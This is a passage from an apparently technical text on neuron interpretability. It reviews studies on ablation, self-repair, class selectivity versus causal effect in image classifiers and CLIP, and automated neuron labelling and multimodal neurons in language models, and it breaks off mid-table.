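### Effects specific to one concept

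A dog neuron should affect how the model handles dogs more than how it handles everything else. A simple measure of this is

specific effect = Δ(target) − Δ(others)

where Δ(target) is the fall in performance on images of the target concept when the researcher ablates the neuron, and Δ(others) is the average fall on images of other concepts. Here are two hypothetical neurons, with falls in accuracy in percentage points:

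| Neuron | Dogs | Other concepts | Specific effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness neuron | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Dog-ear neuron | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Random neurons of similar activity (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Zeroing the brightness neuron does three times as much damage to dog recognition, but almost all of that is general damage. The random neurons should come from the same layer and have similar activations, because zeroing a neuron that is nearly always zero has little effect. The spread of their effects matters as well as the average. If one random neuron in ten had a specific effect of 3.8 or more, the dog-ear neuron's result would be weak evidence.

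Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. In a test set with 1,000 equally common categories, removing a neuron could make the model fail on every dog of one breed, yet this would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, therefore also discuss the largest fall in accuracy for any single class. But with 50 images per class, one extra mistake lowers a class's accuracy by two percentage points, so the largest fall among 1,000 classes will usually be well above zero by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the class using one set of images and measure its fall in accuracy on another.

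Leavitt and Morcos propose a stricter test. If selective neurons are necessary for accuracy, ablating a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, and ablating more selective neurons should lower it further. They would compare this effect with that of ablating a direction that combines several neurons, to see whether the network relies more on the combination.

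Patching also needs controls. In a second study, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as identifying the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then his enemy (Scar). For each question, Yavuz ran the first step alone and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the model's run on the full question. Across three small language models, this made the model favor the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

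Some of this is strong evidence that the neurons carry the intermediate answer. The typical patch raised the logit of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7. But copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin in the median case. Yavuz accepts that part of the effect is disruption, which would happen whatever the other question was about. A random-neuron control can't detect this because it changes the patched neurons but not the source of the activations.

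### Self-repair

In the min(1, *n*₁ + *n*₂) example, the second neuron's activation stays the same when the first is ablated. Networks can also respond to an ablation by changing what later components do, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

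In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, and the final step turns that total into logits. Researchers can therefore calculate two kinds of effect. The direct effect is how much a component's contribution moves a logit when everything else stays at its original value. The total effect is how much the logit moves when the rest of the network also changes in response. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

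McGrath and colleagues found that ablating most layers did less damage than the layers' direct effects implied. They had expected at least as much, since ablation might also break later layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the model's preferred word, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of only about 0.3. Dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, can't be the cause of this compensation, because the model was trained without it.

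A zero total effect is therefore ambiguous, as a toy model in the same paper shows. Let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* is a component that normally equals the input *u*, and *f* is a later component. In the first case, *f* is 0 while *x* is intact but becomes *u* when a researcher removes *x*. The output is always *u* because *f* acts as a backup. In the second case, *f* always equals −*x*, so it cancels *x* and the output is always 0. Removing *x* doesn't change the output in either case, but the network normally uses *x* only in the first. To distinguish the cases, the researcher has to record *f* with and without the ablation.

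Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, which means the model did better without the head.

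Perhaps 30% of this repair came from a component that researchers often ignore. Before a language model calculates its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. With *S* and *S*′ as the divisors before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

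Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.3 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.306, or about −0.11. The 2% change in scale offsets almost two-thirds of the loss, without any other component compensating for the head. Zero-ablation is especially prone to this. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in a small model could raise the logit of the correct word even though the head's direct effect was positive.

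Both studies removed components much larger than a neuron. Their results make it plausible that a network would also compensate for losing one neuron, but neither study measured how much.

### Direct, indirect and second-order effects in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues looked for a measure that would work in CLIP's vision transformer, where they believe many neurons represent the same concept and the network compensates for the loss of any one of them. They compared three effects of an MLP neuron on the vector that CLIP produces for an image.

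The direct effect is what the neuron adds to the class token, the encoder's output position. In CLIP this is nearly the same for every image, so it reveals little about what the neuron does. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the researcher replaces the neuron's activation at every position with its average at that position and recomputes all the later layers. (McGrath and colleagues would call this the total effect.) The second-order effect is the part of the neuron's contribution that reaches the class token through later attention heads and then goes directly to the output.

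For a neuron in layer *l*, the second-order effect on image *I* is

φ(*I*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*I*) × *a*ᵢ(*I*) × *P* *W* *w*

where the sum runs over every later layer, every attention head in it and every position *i*, and

- *p*ᵢ(*I*) is the neuron's activation at position *i*, which is either an image patch or the class token;
- *a*ᵢ(*I*) is the share of attention that the class token gives to position *i* in that head;
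- *w* is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation;
- *W* is the head's own matrix, which converts what the head reads at a position into what it writes to the class token;
- *P* is the final projection into the space that images and captions share.

Only *p*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ depend on the image. If a neuron has an activation of 4 at one patch, and a head gives that patch half its attention, the head passes on 2 units of the fixed vector *PWw*. If the head gives the patch only 1% of its attention, that falls to 0.04 units. A neuron can therefore fire strongly but have almost no second-order effect. The formula leaves out the normalisation steps, which Gandelsman and colleagues included in their experiments.

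They tested the measure on ViT-B-32, a CLIP image encoder with 12 layers, by how well it classified ImageNet photographs. For every neuron in one layer at once, they replaced the effect on each image with its average over about 5,000 images. Layers 8 to 10 mattered most. These are the results for layer 9:

| Effect replaced with its average | Accuracy afterwards | Variance explained by one direction |
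| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to self-repair. Later layers can compensate when the activations are changed, but not when the second-order effects are subtracted from the output. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't make 29.6% the more accurate figure. If later MLP layers normally cancel part of what these neurons contribute, subtracting the contribution while leaving the cancellation in place will exaggerate the damage. The 52.3% figure is a better estimate of how well CLIP would work without the layer's varying signals, while the 29.6% figure is a better guide to how much information passes along the paths in the formula.

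The last column shows how consistently a neuron pushes the output. A single direction accounts for 48.2% of the variation in a neuron's second-order effect across images, but only 11.0% for its indirect effect. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each second-order effect with its component along that direction, plus a constant, accuracy hardly fell, so the rest of the variation is evidently not needed for classifying ImageNet.

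They also found that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing a neuron's effects on all other images with their average made little difference to accuracy, while doing the same to its 100 largest effects lowered accuracy substantially. In ImageNet, 2% of the images is as many as 20 of the 1,000 categories contain, so a single neuron could still affect the output for several unrelated concepts.

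To find out which concepts each neuron's direction corresponds to, Gandelsman and colleagues rebuilt the direction from texts, using either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by a language model. The words for neuron 1517 included "bus" and "wheelchairs", as well as "percussion", which the neuron pushes the output away from. The descriptions for neuron 2137 included a lime garnish, sweets in glass containers and a melting ice lolly. These could belong to one topic, but many neurons had lists as mixed as that of neuron 2914, which included limousines and Bullmastiffs.

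Some of this variety may come from the method. Accuracy approached its original level only with 128 texts per neuron, and a search for 128 texts will return 128 even if the neuron represents one concept that no single text captures. The images on which a neuron has its largest effects also show unrelated things, such as cars and boats, and this is stronger evidence that the neuron represents several concepts.

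In a further experiment, the researchers selected the 200 neurons whose directions best matched a category's name, averaged their activation maps and used the result to separate the object from its background. This classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method. So neurons that push the output towards a category also tend to fire where the object is.

They also used the texts to predict CLIP's mistakes. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they found words that the relevant neurons linked to the wrong class, then had an image generator make pictures combining those words with the right class. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 such dog pictures as deer, compared with 6.3 when the words came from indirect effects and 0.3 when they came from random neurons. For the other four pairs, the rate was between 5.3 and 8.0. Like the word "trash" written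 on a photograph, these pictures change many activations at once, so they don't show that a particular neuron caused the mistake.

The study's main gap is that it never ablated one neuron alone. Its accuracy figures are for a whole layer of thousands of neurons, and they are consistent with no single neuron being necessary for anything. The formula also misses some of a neuron's effect on the output, because it leaves out the neuron's influence on where later heads direct their attention and on neurons in later MLP layers. In a larger CLIP encoder, ablating a layer's second-order effects did less damage, and the damage was spread over more layers.

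### Removing neurons in groups

The obvious remedy for redundancy is to ablate several neurons together, but a layer of 3,000 neurons has about 4.5 million pairs and about 10¹⁸ groups of six. Researchers therefore need a way to choose groups without testing every one.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by how fast the prediction would change with that activation. They then grouped neurons that repeatedly ranked among the most influential on the same prompts. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". They tested this group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without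 regard to whether the group seemed active. They intervened only in the six layers that contain these neurons, and in some tests kept four other neurons that are influential on nearly any text.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the group of six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except the four | 3.15 | 0.38 |
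| Remove all MLP neurons except the six and the four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons, or any single neuron from the group, hardly changed most predictions. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to redundant votes. Ablating one neuron at a time would have missed the group, even though removing the whole group changes the top word's probability by 0.42, from an average of 0.57.

This test of sufficiency differs from raising a neuron's activation on a blank image. It checks whether the six neurons are enough without the rest of the 86,016 in their layers, while the attention heads and the other 26 layers run normally. It does not show that activating the six would produce a vowel in an unrelated sentence. Oddly, removing the six changed the output more, as measured by KL divergence, than removing nearly all the neurons in those layers. The other neurons may push the output towards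 words that don't fit "an" when the six aren't there to outweigh them.

The method misses neurons that are completely redundant. In the min(1, *n*₁ + *n*₂) model, a small change to either neuron on a dog image leaves the score at 1, so the method estimates zero influence for both and would not find them. Using this method, Shilov and colleagues could account for even one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, though some of the other prompts may involve computations spread over too many neurons.

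Once researchers have identified a group of neurons, they can test every subset of it. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each two-step question. Between one and eight neurons were enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group had this effect, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs checking on new questions. If it holds, the number of neurons that can change an answer depends partly on how close the model already was to giving a different one.

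## When selectivity and causal effect disagree

A neuron can respond only to pictures of beds and still make no difference to how a network handles beds. The table shows this conflict and two others:

| Conflict | Example | Usual mechanism | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective, but without effect | A neuron fires only for beds, and removing it changes nothing | Redundancy: other neurons carry the same information | Remove the neurons together |
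| Effective, but unselective | A neuron fires for edges in most pictures, and removing it lowers accuracy on everything | General-purpose computation: many concepts depend on the neuron | Compare the damage across concepts |
| Selective for one concept, but affects another | A neuron fires for business rivalry and makes the word "war" more likely | What drives a neuron differs from what it writes to later layers | Test the neuron's output separately from its input |

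If ten neurons respond to beds, removing any one of them usually has little effect on the model's output, and self-repair can hide the loss further. Morcos and colleagues point out that training with dropout can encourage this redundancy, because a network can become robust to dropout by copying the same information to several units. A selective neuron can also lack an effect for simpler reasons, such as later layers giving it almost no weight.

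Unselective neurons often have large causal effects because many of the network's outputs depend on them. A network must detect edges to recognise nearly anything, for example, and in some language models that take images, removing a few neurons disables the whole model.

The third conflict is possible because a neuron has two separate sets of weights. In a simple transformer MLP,

*n* = *f*(*w*ᵢₙ · *x*)

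contribution = *n* × *w*ₒᵤₜ

where *x* is the vector the neuron reads and *f* is a fixed function. The input weights *w*ᵢₙ determine what makes the neuron fire, and the output weights *w*ₒᵤₜ determine what it adds for later layers to read. Nothing in training requires the two to concern the same concept. A mismatch may even be useful, since "war" is a good guess after "bidding".

### Selective units in image classifiers

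The best-known dispute about selectivity and causal effect began when Morcos and colleagues asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. They shuffled some of the training labels, which forces a network to memorise, and then ablated the trained networks by setting more and more units to zero. Networks that had memorised more lost accuracy faster. They also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

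They then asked whether networks rely more on selective units than on others. They zeroed one unit at a time and compared the rise in test loss, a measure of error over all classes, with the unit's class selectivity, measured by the index that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, would be 1 if removing a more selective unit always raised the loss more. It was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where removing more selective units tended to raise the loss *less*. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

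Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network, and later layers showed no relationship. Depth alone could produce part of the overall correlation, because early units were less selective on average and zeroing them did more damage. The selectivity index may also have weakened the relationship between selectivity and causal effect, because it can be high for a unit that is silent on most images, and zeroing such a unit changes little. But Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which would be low for such a unit, so the index can't be the whole explanation.

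They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network, and that such units might even harm its performance.

### Damage to one class at a time

Test loss, like overall accuracy, can hide serious damage to a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the damage to each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs showing 365 kinds of scene, and removed one unit at a time.

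One unit in the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Averaged over 365 classes, those two falls lower overall accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, no single unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

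Some of this is chance, as it is whenever the largest fall is picked from many classes. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit reversed the result on ten of them in every class, with gains and losses equally likely, the largest fall would typically be about 4 points. Chance can't explain falls of 23 or 50 points, but it could account for a good part of many smaller ones.

Zhou and colleagues also controlled for this problem. They randomly rotated a layer's activations so that each new coordinate mixed many units, then set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. They again took the largest fall over all classes, so chance inflates both sets of figures. Removing real units generally caused larger falls than removing these random directions, so the class-specific damage comes from the units themselves and not just from removing something from the layer.

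In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class. To see how both can be true, suppose that removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 20 points in two of 365 classes, while removing a general-purpose unit lowers it by one point in every class. Removing the general-purpose unit does about nine times as much damage to overall accuracy (1 point against 0.11), but removing the selective unit does 20 times as much damage to the worst-affected class.

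Ablating a unit does not always do the most damage to the class for which the unit is most selective. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for only 38% of units from two networks that it had not seen, though selectivity is still informative, since random guessing would be right for about 0.3%. Some of the errors may be confusions between similar classes, such as bedrooms and hotel rooms.

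Each class also depends on several units. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal hurt a given class most. On average, the class lost about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

The training method partly determines how much a class depends on one unit. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer during training, the largest drop in any class's accuracy from removing a unit became much smaller for all the units in that layer, and fewer of them matched a concept in Network Dissection. One would expect this if dropout spreads information over more units.

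### Training networks to be more or less selective

These ablations show what finished networks depend on, but not whether the networks needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the training itself. They trained networks to minimise

loss = classification loss − *α* × mean class selectivity

A negative *α* penalises selectivity and a positive *α* rewards it. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

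In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training gave a mean selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. Penalizing selectivity with *α* = −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and it declined further once selectivity fell below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting tested, to about 25% at *α* = 5.

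Reducing selectivity in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 had little effect on accuracy and did not improve it. Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity in a ResNet-20 by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, while reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2%. In a network similar to VGG-16, reducing selectivity by a factor of ten lowered accuracy by about 1%.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the linear combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than move it. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the combinations' selectivity hardly changed, so class-selective directions remained near the output even when single units were much less selective.

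A more important limitation is that class selectivity can miss units that represent concepts other than the classes themselves. Six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals. A perfect animal neuron, equally active for those six and inactive for the other four, would have a class selectivity of only 0.29. The ResNet-20's average under ordinary training was 0.22, so a network could contain many clean detectors of broad concepts and still score low. The experiment shows that a network can classify well with little class selectivity in its units, but not that it can do without units for wheels, fur or animals.

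Most of the dispute disappears once the questions are separated. Overall accuracy doesn't depend especially on class-selective units, but accuracy on particular classes often does. A network trained to have fewer such units can do just as well, but an ordinary AlexNet may still rely on its bed unit to recognise youth hostels. Training a network this way shows that another solution exists, but not how a network trained in the usual way reaches its answers.

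The evidence only partly supports the claim that selective units are harmful. Raising selectivity above its natural level harmed all three networks, but lowering it improved only one.

Redundancy may also hide some of the importance of selective units. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study in which Rana Ali Amjad and others confirmed the weak results for ablating single units, but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they removed units cumulatively.

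### GPT-4's labels tested by observation and intervention

Three studies of text-only language models also found that selectivity and causal effect can disagree. These studies are not direct evidence about neurons that respond to images.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its label, and the researchers scored the label by how closely these predictions matched the real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these labels in two ways.

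For the observational test, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of labels did. GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large text collection for other passages that made each neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fitted them.

The neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. The first figure is sensitivity and the second is precision, as defined earlier, although the paper calls them precision and recall respectively. The 50% figure depends partly on how many passages of each kind were in the test. A neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on "1959" but missed "2003", and one labelled "color-related words" missed "magenta". The mean F1 was 0.56,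 compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did not tend to have a higher F1.

The intervention test used tasks whose answers depend on a concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers also ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", recorded the activations of some neurons, and copied them into its run on the first prompt. If those neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. Other tasks involved converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital.

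Huang and colleagues ran this test on groups of the 300 neurons, not on each neuron separately. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by the scores of their labels, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on, up to all of them. They compared this ranking with a random one and with a ranking by measured selectivity, in which the top neurons were those most active on the relevant words and least active on the other words in the test.

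Huang and colleagues found that, on most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answer about as often as swapping random ones. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but neurons chosen by measured selectivity did far better still. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest measured selectivity accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and on no task did changing a single neuron change the answer in the expected way.

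The neurons with the highest measured selectivity had a large effect as a group, so selectivity and causal effect agreed quite well here, and the labels failed. This result therefore doesn't establish that neurons can be selective for a concept without affecting how the model handles it. The comparison somewhat favours measured selectivity, because the researchers calculated it on words from the test itself.

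### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

Even an accurate description of what makes a neuron fire may not describe its effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three ways of collecting evidence for a label, which a language model then summarised in words:

- The input-based method collects the text that activates the unit most.
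- Vocabulary projection multiplies the unit's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into word scores, and lists the words with the highest and lowest results. It doesn't run the model on any text.
- The token-change method sets the unit to a high value on 32 random pieces of text and lists the words whose scores change most.

The researchers tested whether each label described what activated the unit and how the unit affected the model's output. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random units, at strengths that changed the next-word predictions by similar amounts.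 A second language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The study covered 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Input-based labels passed the input test for 85.6% of them, compared with 74% for token-change labels and 71.2% for vocabulary projection. The output-based labels did better on the output test. The study also covered sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network learns from a layer's activations. The table gives results for some of these:

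| Features | Input-based label: input test | Input-based label: output test | Token-change label: input test | Token-change label: output test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP layers | 56.4% | 49.6% | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4% | 44.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2 small, MLP layers | 39.7% | 34.0% | 6.1% | 36.5% |

For GPT-2's MLP features, input-based labels identified the feature's effect no better than chance. But the token-change labels were hardly better, and in all three rows the gap on the output test is within the margin of error. Output-based labels had a clearer advantage in Gemma-2, another language model. The input scores can be far below 50% because a label also fails if the feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences.

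Giving the labelling model all three kinds of evidence raised the input scores in the table to 50–63%, while output scores were 37–52%. For MLP units in general, even the best labels matched the amplified text only about half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes it harder to steer the model through a single MLP unit.

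They also compared input-based and vocabulary-projection labels by hand for 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on references to political events but promotes words for days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear connection. These percentages apply only to labels that had passed both tests, so they don't show how common each relationship is among all features, and they may not hold for neurons.

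When the labels for what activates a unit and what it causes are both accurate, neither is enough to establish what the unit represents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Using it to detect war would produce false alarms on business news, and amplifying it to make the model discuss business would produce text about war.

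For CLIP, the closest equivalent to an output-based label is the set of texts Gandelsman and colleagues used to describe each neuron's second-order effect. These texts describe what a neuron adds to CLIP's image vector, so they also need a separate check against the images that activate the neuron.

### Neurons for one sense of a word

An ambiguous word such as "bank" allows a finer test, because a researcher can change the meaning while the word stays the same. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word. For every MLP neuron they calculated

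sense selectivity = |mean for sense A − mean for sense B| / standard deviation

They called neurons above 2 "sense-selective". Neurons below 0.5 with above-median activation were "sense-blind", meaning they fire for the word whatever it means. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer of GPT-2 were sense-selective. Some of those may have passed the cut-off by chance, since there were as few as five sentences per sense. With five sentences, about 1.3% of neurons would pass by chance if activations followed a normal distribution, compared with about 0.03% with ten.

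For 53 words, they then took groups of 142 selected GPT-2 neurons and replaced each neuron's activation at the position of the ambiguous word with its average. They measured the resulting change in perplexity, which rises when the model predicts text less well.

| Neurons ablated | Change on sense-A sentences | Change on sense-B sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
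| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating the neurons for either sense damaged that sense more than the other, so here selectivity does predict which concept an ablation will affect. The evidence is much weaker for sense A than for sense B. Ablating the neurons selective for sense A changed the perplexity of sense-A sentences by 0.55, while ablating random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the opposite direction. The 0.55 is hard to judge without knowing how much the result varies between random groups. In a separate measurement, GPT-2 favoured words that fitted the right sense 73% of the time. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, and ablating sense-blind ones lowered it by less than one.

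The sense-blind neurons are probably redundant. A classifier using only their activations could identify the word about 85% of the time, yet ablating them changed little. Classifiers using the sense-selective or random neurons did about equally well, so many other neurons carry the same information about the word.

In larger models, sense-selective neurons differed less from other neurons in causal effect. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as ablating the same number of sense-blind or random neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.2 to 2.1.

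## Concept neurons in language models that take images

In a language model that takes images, a neuron's input can come from a picture while its output makes a word more likely. Researchers therefore call a neuron in these models multimodal if it fires at the image regions showing something and its output weights favour words for the same thing. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) still describes the earlier work in roughly these terms. The definition differs from the one for CLIP, where a neuron counts as multimodal if it fires for both photographs and written words.

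*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) used one of the simplest designs for such a model. A single linear layer connects an image encoder to GPT-J, a text-only language model with six billion parameters, and training changes only that layer. The patches fill the first 196 positions of the sequence, the words "A picture of" follow, and GPT-J continues with a caption. Researchers can interpret an MLP neuron in GPT-J in two ways:

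- For image regions, they arrange the neuron's activations at the 196 patches in a 14-by-14 grid and enlarge it to the size of the picture.
- For output words, they use vocabulary projection, described earlier for text-only models, to list the words that the neuron's output weights favour most.

Unit 2019 in layer 14 of GPT-J activates strongly on horses in pictures, and its output weights promote the words "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

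Both methods are approximate. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at one patch may represent something elsewhere in the picture. The word list doesn't account for what later layers do with the neuron's output. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that the neuron fires when the word "horse" is in the prompt.

### Neurons in a frozen text-only model

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) described the horse neuron in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They paired GPT-J with BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, so the linear layer between them was the only part trained on captioned images.

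They first checked whether this layer already turned patches into something like words, by finding the words nearest to each converted patch and using CLIP to score how well those words matched the picture. The layer apparently didn't, since the average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human captions. They concluded that the translation from picture to word happens inside GPT-J.

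To find the neurons responsible, they had the model caption a picture and gave every neuron a score for the first noun in the caption:

score = *Z* × ∂*y*/∂*Z*

Here *Z* is the neuron's value at one patch, before its activation function, and *y* is the noun's logit. The derivative is the rate at which the logit changes with *Z*, so the score roughly estimates how much ablating the neuron would lower the logit. A neuron with a *Z* of 2 and a derivative of 0.01 scores 0.02, which is near the top of the range in the published examples. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all 458,752 neurons.

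For each picture, Schwettmann and colleagues took the 100 neurons with the highest scores and called a neuron interpretable if at least seven of its top ten output words were English words of three or more letters. About half passed. This filter removes word fragments, but it doesn't check whether the words relate to each other or to the picture.

They separately tested whether the neurons' output words matched the picture. The words' CLIP score averaged 23.43, close to the 23.62 for the model's own captions, and fell to 21.74 when they paired neurons with random pictures. But they used only the best score among each picture's neurons, so a typical neuron scores lower. For one picture, the five highest-scoring neurons had output words for young animals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects.

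Some high-scoring neurons have no visible connection to a concept. The supplement lists the top 20 neurons for each of seven pictures. A neuron in layer 9 whose output words include "lihood" and "Advertisements" appears on five of these lists, including ones where other neurons promote words for tennis, food and rivers. It seems to matter for many captions without representing anything in them.

### Do the neurons track objects?

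Schwettmann and colleagues compared activation maps with the outlines people had drawn around objects in COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. They measured how much the top 5% of each map overlapped with the object. In all 12 categories they tested, the selected neurons' maps overlapped with the object more than those of random neurons from the same layers.

This is evidence that the neurons respond to the right part of the picture when the object is there. It doesn't test sensitivity or specificity, because the threshold seems to apply to each picture separately. Every picture has a top 5%, so a horse neuron would count as firing somewhere even in a picture of a kitchen.

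A second experiment came closer to testing both. For each of ten ImageNet categories, the researchers took 200 training images and chose the 20 interpretable neurons that most often ranked in the top 100. They averaged these neurons' activations over validation images from all ten categories. Each set of neurons was most active on its own category.

This is the study's best evidence of selectivity because it uses new images. But the result is an average over 20 neurons, many images and every patch in each image. As with the CCMAS index, a few strong responses could produce a high average for neurons that are silent on most images of the category. The researchers say that neurons activate "more frequently" on their own category, but an average activation doesn't measure frequency. The comparison also covers only nine other categories, chosen to be diverse, so it provides little evidence about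 false alarms on similar things, such as donkeys for a horse neuron.

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) says that Schwettmann and colleagues found neurons that systematically respond to specific visual concepts. This claim is stronger than the evidence, because a systematic response would mean a high hit rate for a given neuron, and Schwettmann and colleagues did not measure hit rates.

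### Ablating up to 6,400 neurons

To test causal effect, they ranked the neurons for each picture by score, ablated more and more of them, and measured the probability of the original noun. Ablating the top 6,400, or 1.4% of all neurons, lowered it by 80% on average. Ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. Here is how some captions changed:

| Original caption | After ablating the top 100 | After ablating the top 6,400 | After ablating 6,400 random neurons |
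| --- | --- | --- | --- |
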